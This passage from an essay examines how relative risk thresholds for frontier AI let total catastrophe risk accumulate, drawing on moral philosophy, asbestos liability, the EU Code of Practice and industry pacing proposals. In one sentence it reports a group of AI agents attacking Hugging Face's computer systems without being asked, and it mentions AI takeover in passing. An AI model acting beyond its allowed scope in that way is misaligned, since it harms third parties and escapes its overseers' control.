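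Glover answers that a harm too small to notice still counts in proportion to its size. A bandit who takes a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches does as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch. The same reasoning applies to AI developers whose small risks add up, like the two with a 1 percent risk each. But it does not cover the third developer in the table, whose contribution is small because the others would probably cause the catastrophe without it.

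Derek Parfit took up that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter changed whether the victim died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he limits the responsible group to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The three developers could remove the risk only if all of them stopped, so all three belong to the group.

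Parfit also thought that "someone else will do it" is sometimes a good reason. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. I could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own. If a fifth person is ready to take my place on the platform, I should go and save the ten. My share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, but that is no reason to stay, since the hundred miners will live either way.

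So people are right to ask what difference they would make when deciding where their effort will do the most good. An AI developer might do the most good by persuading the others to stop instead of joining them. The developer could reply that it can persuade them only by working at the frontier itself, which brings the dispute back to the third premise. If that premise is false, a rival's readiness to do the same harm does not excuse taking part in it.

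Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the companies protected its workers. If one had, the worker would still have been exposed at the other four mines and fallen ill, so each company can say its own failure made no difference. At least four of the five would have had to protect their workers to prevent the disease. Even so, courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable.

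An AI developer that weakens its safeguards because a competitor has done so could face the same treatment. Its position might be worse than if it had never adopted the safeguards, because adopting them showed that it knew about the risk. The threat of a lawsuit helps deter harms that leave someone to sue and a court to hear the case, but it does little to deter human extinction. For that risk, regulation would have to hold each contributor responsible before the harm happens.

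### Leaving or staying at a frontier company

Employees face the same argument on a smaller scale. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier AI companies. An engineer might answer that somebody else would take over the job within weeks, so leaving would not slow anything down.

That answer also weakens the usual reason for staying. If a company can easily replace a safety researcher with someone as good, the researcher achieves little by staying and, like Parfit's rescuer, may do more good elsewhere. The case for staying is strongest for people who would be hard to replace, perhaps because they understand a company's systems unusually well or because managers listen to them. But a hard-to-replace engineer who works mainly on making models more capable has an unusually strong reason to leave.

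A public call to leave asks many people to act together, so it should not be judged by the effect of one resignation. A company that can replace one experienced researcher could hardly replace several hundred at once. If Amodei is right that companies change their behaviour when a few job candidates explain why they went elsewhere, a large number of departures should influence them even more.

The main danger is that only the most careful people would resign. In the three-developer example, if the careful company loses its safety-minded staff and becomes as careless as its rivals without slowing down, the total risk rises from 76.1 to 89.3 percent. If the departures instead shut the company down, the total risk is 86.4 percent if its rivals carry on as before, and 67.5 percent if they slow down enough that each one's chance of success drops to 50 percent. Someone deciding whether to resign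 therefore needs to judge whether the company would lose more of its caution or more of its speed.

Employees who stay can refuse particular work, report concerns and press for outside review. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections make staying more defensible if employees use them. An employee who stays to restrain the company but would never object to anything it does contributes to the same risk as a colleague who has no safety concerns.

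## Whether relative thresholds let total risk keep rising

A company that compares its model with its rivals' models may add only a little risk, but the next company then includes that model in its own comparison. Critics of relative thresholds argue that a long series of these small increases, each acceptable on its own, can therefore lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

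To state the objection exactly, suppose a regulator approves any release that adds at most a to the existing risk of catastrophe, and the existing risk includes every system already on the market. If R₀ is the risk at the start and Rₙ the risk after n releases, the rule guarantees only that

Rₙ ≤ R₀ + n × a

A relative threshold puts no limit on total risk, because the risk added by each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. It also never requires the risk to come back down. An absolute threshold would block the next release once total risk reached the limit, however little that release added.

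### Half a percentage point at a time

Suppose the limit on added risk is 0.5 percentage points, and each new model has an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Every model passes. After 20 releases, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5 percent

and after 139 releases it is above 50 percent. If each developer releases four models a year, the total depends heavily on how many developers there are:

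| Developers | Releases per year | Total risk over one year | Total risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 10 | 40 | 18% | 63% |

The limit on each model is the same in every row. Developers who release at the same time may also measure added risk against the same baseline. If ten companies each release a model on the same day, each can truthfully report adding half a point to the previous day's risk, although together they added 4.9 points.

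The rule actually permits more than this. A system that would carry a risk s on its own adds only s × (1 − R) to a world where the risk is already R, because it makes no difference if something else causes the catastrophe anyway. The highest permitted risk for a single system is therefore

s = a / (1 − R)

Suppose a threshold lets each AI system add at most 0.5 percentage points to the total probability of catastrophe. The highest allowed chance that a system causes a catastrophe, given that nothing else does, is then 0.5 percent when there is no other risk, 1 percent when the other risk is 50 percent, and 5 percent when it is 90 percent. If there were no other risk at the start and every system used its full allowance, the total would reach 99.5 percent after 199 systems, and the 200th could be certain to kill everyone and still pass.

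These figures count the risk from each release only once. If models stay in use and each has a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, 20 of them have a combined rate of 10 percent a year, which gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade. Withdrawing old models would reduce that risk, but a test applied only to new releases creates no incentive to withdraw them.

The arithmetic also assumes that the risks are independent. If all 20 models instead shared one possible flaw, which was either fatal in all of them or harmless in all of them, the total would stay at 0.5 percent. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, since companies build them with similar technology. But more developers also means more competition, which could make each release riskier than the last. The total may therefore rise more slowly than in the table, but a relative threshold doesn't stop it from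 rising.

### Smaller steps and shared blame

A developer can also pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps. A model that raised the risk from zero to 5 percent would fail, but ten successive models that each raised it by half a percentage point could all pass and reach the same level, perhaps by the same date. Small steps have an advantage if people learn from the third model before anyone builds the fourth. But that helps only if somebody is prepared to stop after the third, and a rule that applies to each step separately never gives them a reason to stop.

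Dividing the risk among developers helps less than it may seem. Between three and ten companies are at the frontier, depending on how one counts. If their systems carried a total risk of 10 percent, each company's equal share would be between 1 and 3.3 percent. Few people who reject a 10 percent chance of extinction would accept a 1 percent chance. A company's measured addition to the total risk can be far smaller than its share when several systems would each cause the same catastrophe, but having several such systems makes the situation worse.

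Regulators in other dangerous fields do not accept this excuse. Suppose a laboratory handles viruses so carelessly that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month, or about 11 percent a year. If a second laboratory turns out to be equally careless, the combined yearly risk is about 21 percent. No sensible regulator would treat the second laboratory's carelessness as a reason to tolerate the first's.

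A defender of the AI companies could reply that nobody builds advanced AI merely because the added risk is small, and that some developers build it because they believe they are improving the odds of a good future. That may be their motive, but a marginal test also permits companies that make no effort to improve those odds. It also makes it seem normal for each company to judge the risk of its own step, even though the companies most need an agreement not to build systems that are too dangerous.

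### How safety standards erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparing models with those of competitors could weaken safety standards across the industry. In a "race to the bottom", one company drops a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a commercial disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard. In the "boiling frog" version, several companies lower their standards in small steps that each seem reasonable, and the total risk builds up without anyone noticing. A gradual decline is less likely than a sudden collapse to provoke a public backlash, unless researchers or journalists notice the trend or it contributes to a visible accident.

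OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to would slow a race to the bottom. If a rival's safeguards stopped 60 percent of attacks, OpenAI could weaken its own from 95 to 61 percent, but no further. But if another company's safeguards later dropped to 40 percent, OpenAI could weaken its own again.

Standards can also weaken because companies use different criteria. Under its policy, Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks, so it might accept weaker safeguards on a model it considers especially useful. A competitor that uses Meta's model as its baseline could then weaken its own safeguards, even if its model brought no comparable benefit.

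The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the gradual version "risk creep". If companies ask only whether a model makes some "net new" harm possible, several models may each stay below that threshold but together increase the risk considerably. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. These admissions are notable because the Forum's members include the companies whose policies it describes.

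There is some evidence that safety commitments weaken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 12 companies' policies for the nonprofit SaferAI, compares two versions of the policy of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues caution that a change in a public document may not reflect a change in practice. The case also doesn't show that a relative threshold was to blame, since companies under commercial pressure might weaken any voluntary promise.

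### When other dangers set the allowance

Releasing an AI model does not raise a limit based on the natural extinction rate, because it does not make asteroid impacts more common. But a limit based on the other catastrophes that AI might prevent rises when those catastrophes become more likely. If AI would remove half of the other existential risk, the break-even AI risk is 2.6 percent when the other risk is 5 percent, and 5.3 percent when it is 10 percent. Governments that made nuclear war or pandemics more likely would therefore increase the AI risk that this argument could justify.

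Someone who cares only about survival can reasonably accept more risk from AI when other risks rise, just as a patient whose disease gets worse may sensibly accept a more dangerous treatment. But this becomes a problem if the AI industry, which wants the larger allowance, has helped to raise those other risks. Suppose that AI models make engineered pandemics easier and so raise the risk from other sources from 3 to 6 percent. The break-even risk for a later system that would halve that risk then rises from 1.5 to 3.1 percent.

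The rule for timing a launch has the same property. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining launch risk each year, doubling the background risk from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year raises the tolerable launch risk from about 1 to about 2 percent. A regulator could break this loop by excluding dangers created by AI from the background risk. It would then have to refuse some launches that, by this calculation, would improve humanity's chances from that point on. Refusing them might still be worthwhile if it stopped companies from creating such dangers.

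### Would a fixed limit hand the lead to someone else?

The usual reply to the ratchet objection is that less careful companies would overtake a developer that paused alone. Anthropic gave this argument for dropping its implied promise to pause. The Frontier Model Forum likewise doubts that a developer could keep to a fixed standard for long without rules that cover the whole industry or several countries.

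Suppose the limit is 1 percent. A careful developer has a system with a 2 percent risk, and a rival will soon release one with a 5 percent risk. If the careful developer stops, the total risk is 5 percent. If it goes ahead and its system keeps the rival's off the market, the total is 2 percent, so the reply is correct. But if people end up using both systems and the risks are independent, the total is

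1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 percent

and the careful developer has made things worse. The reply therefore works only if the careful system would replace or restrain the rival's. Arriving first is not enough. The rival must also be close behind and unwilling to stop.

The reply is strongest for protection against theft. A hostile government that wants a powerful model needs to steal only one, so guarding one of three equally capable models achieves little if the other two are easy to steal. Google similarly wrote in its safety policy that the social value of some protections is "significantly reduced" unless companies adopt them widely.

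This reply is weaker where followers depend on the leader. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. If they are right, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than it fears. In any case, the reply applies only if some developers can ignore the limit.

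### Ways to stop the ratchet

A regulator could freeze the baseline by comparing every new release with the world as it was on a fixed date, such as the end of 2022. If all the AI released since then may add at most half a percentage point of risk in total, the first model in the earlier example uses up the whole allowance and the second fails. The limit has to cover all developers together, because if each compares only its own model with the world of 2022, ten developers can still add 4.9 points between them. A frozen baseline also becomes harder to estimate with time, because by 2040 nobody will know what the world would have been like without the AI released since 2022.

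**Adding an absolute ceiling.** A release would have to pass two tests:

added risk ≤ a

total risk after the release ≤ C

With a at 0.5 percentage points and C at 5 percent, the first ten models pass and the eleventh fails, although it is no more dangerous than the first. The ceiling stops total risk from rising indefinitely, but it favours whoever releases first, and a careless company could use up the allowance before a careful one was ready. The regulator would need to divide the allowance among developers, or let a company gain room by withdrawing an old model. It would also need a rule for when total risk is already above the ceiling. It could reasonably approve only releases that lower the total, since refusing those as well would keep the risk high.

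A ceiling on total risk requires an estimate of the total, which is harder to make than an estimate of a difference. But without that estimate, a regulator cannot know whether the total is still tolerable after many small additions. Uncertainty about the total is therefore a reason to set a cautious ceiling rather than none.

Limiting the yearly increase in risk only slows the rise by itself. If the whole industry may add only half a percentage point a year, total risk takes 20 years instead of one to reach 9.5 percent. The limit can stop the rise if people also reduce the risk from existing systems. For example, if better defences remove 10 percent of the accumulated risk each year while new models add half a point, the total levels off at 5 percent, because the yearly reduction then equals the addition. A separate limit for each company would multiply the permitted increase by the number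 of companies. A limit proportional to existing risk would be no better, since a risk that grows by 10 percent a year doubles in just over seven years.

Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than risk. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check how AI companies use their computing power, and that companies shift much of it from research on making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of this computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year agreeing on something more durable.

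The European railway rule GAMAB requires new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones, so it permits effectively no increase in risk. The rule can also reduce risk over time, because a safer signalling system raises the standard for the next one.

This works because a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, but AI models often stay in use alongside their successors. If an old model and a new one each carry an independent 1 percent risk, the total risk is almost 2 percent. The rule also allows whatever level of risk exists when it takes effect to continue, and nobody has shown that today's level of AI risk is acceptable.

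The Frontier Model Forum mentions a related idea, in which developers promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current standards and to share enough information for others to check. Unlike the railway rule, this promise compares safeguards rather than the resulting danger. A more capable model with the same safeguards could be much more dangerous than its predecessor, so every company could keep the promise while the total risk rose.

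If developers had to report the total risk with each of the 20 releases in the example, as well as the half point that the new model added, readers of the last report would see 9.5 percent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would require frontier developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk and have independent evaluators examine their work. Publishing the total wouldn't block any release, but it would make gradual change much harder to miss. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that companies should state their risk tolerance explicitly so that outsiders can see when they loosen it. All 12 companies in their review scored below 25 percent on this, mostly because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them.

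### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has gone further than most governments in asking companies to say what they consider acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must set criteria for deciding whether each serious risk from its model is acceptable. For four risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, and at least one level must be above what the model has reached. The four are

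- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,
- loss of control,
- large-scale cyberattacks, and
- harmful manipulation.

The company must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if it finds both the individual risks and the "overall systemic risk" acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. It must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

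This has the form of an absolute threshold, since the company has to justify the total risk from its model, not just the increase over the previous one. But the company chooses the criteria, and "overall" covers all the risks from one model, not the combined risk from all models. Twenty models with a risk of 0.5 percent each could all meet a criterion of 0.5 percent, and the Code doesn't limit their combined risk, which would be about 9.5 percent.

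The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' 2025 policies with this part of the Code. It found no public safety policy from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their thresholds in words. xAI set numerical thresholds, such as requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 prohibited questions about biology and chemistry. But these measure a model's behaviour in a test, and xAI did not connect them to any particular catastrophe.

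The Code allows comparisons with other models in two places. It exempts a model from the security rules if anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But each release of a stronger downloadable model widens the exemption, so here the least protected model does set the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may also use competitors' models as a baseline when deciding on safeguards against misuse or loss of control.

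A company can also avoid some work, such as updating its safety report every six months, by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on tests of relevant capabilities and must not create any materially different danger. This resembles the railway rule, but adds two useful conditions. The company must have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which would be hard to show for most competitors' models. The reference must also normally have gone through the full assessment, which makes it harder to build a long chain of models that are each slightly worse than the last. Models released before the Code can serve as references without that assessment unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

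### Amodei's plan to bind every developer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry instead of asking one company to stop. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

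The plan has three steps, each needing more cooperation than the last. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government help to do this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The order makes sense because no company could rely on its rivals' promises without a way to check them.

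Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that it would let the government block training runs as well as releases. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research, but now prefers to block models that reach a given level of capability without safety and security to match. Under such a rule, the regulator would look only at the model and its safeguards, so a careless competitor could not loosen the standard. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, so the federal standard would be a minimum.

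Matching each model's safeguards to its capabilities would not limit total risk, because each model could still leave some risk, and those risks would add up across many models. Limiting the total would require a ceiling for the whole industry, or evidence that the risk left over from each model was extremely small.

The outline also includes a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to build the next one. Parekh reports in an earlier post that Amodei suggests the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines that, once rapid self-improvement starts, extremely dangerous systems might be only six generations of Claude away. On that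 assumption, Anthropic's waits would add up to 84 days, and the legal ones to between 12 and 18 months. A waiting period limits how fast the risk grows, but it doesn't limit the total unless somebody uses the time to make the next model safer.

OpenAI's leaders published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Like Amodei's proposal, this would tie the limit to safety rather than to competitors, but OpenAI named no government role and no means of enforcement. A company that doubted its rivals would comply would have the same reason to break the limit as it has now.

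A law in one country doesn't restrain developers in others. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. America's speed would then depend on China's, so even this much more cautious plan relies on a relative limit if cooperation fails.
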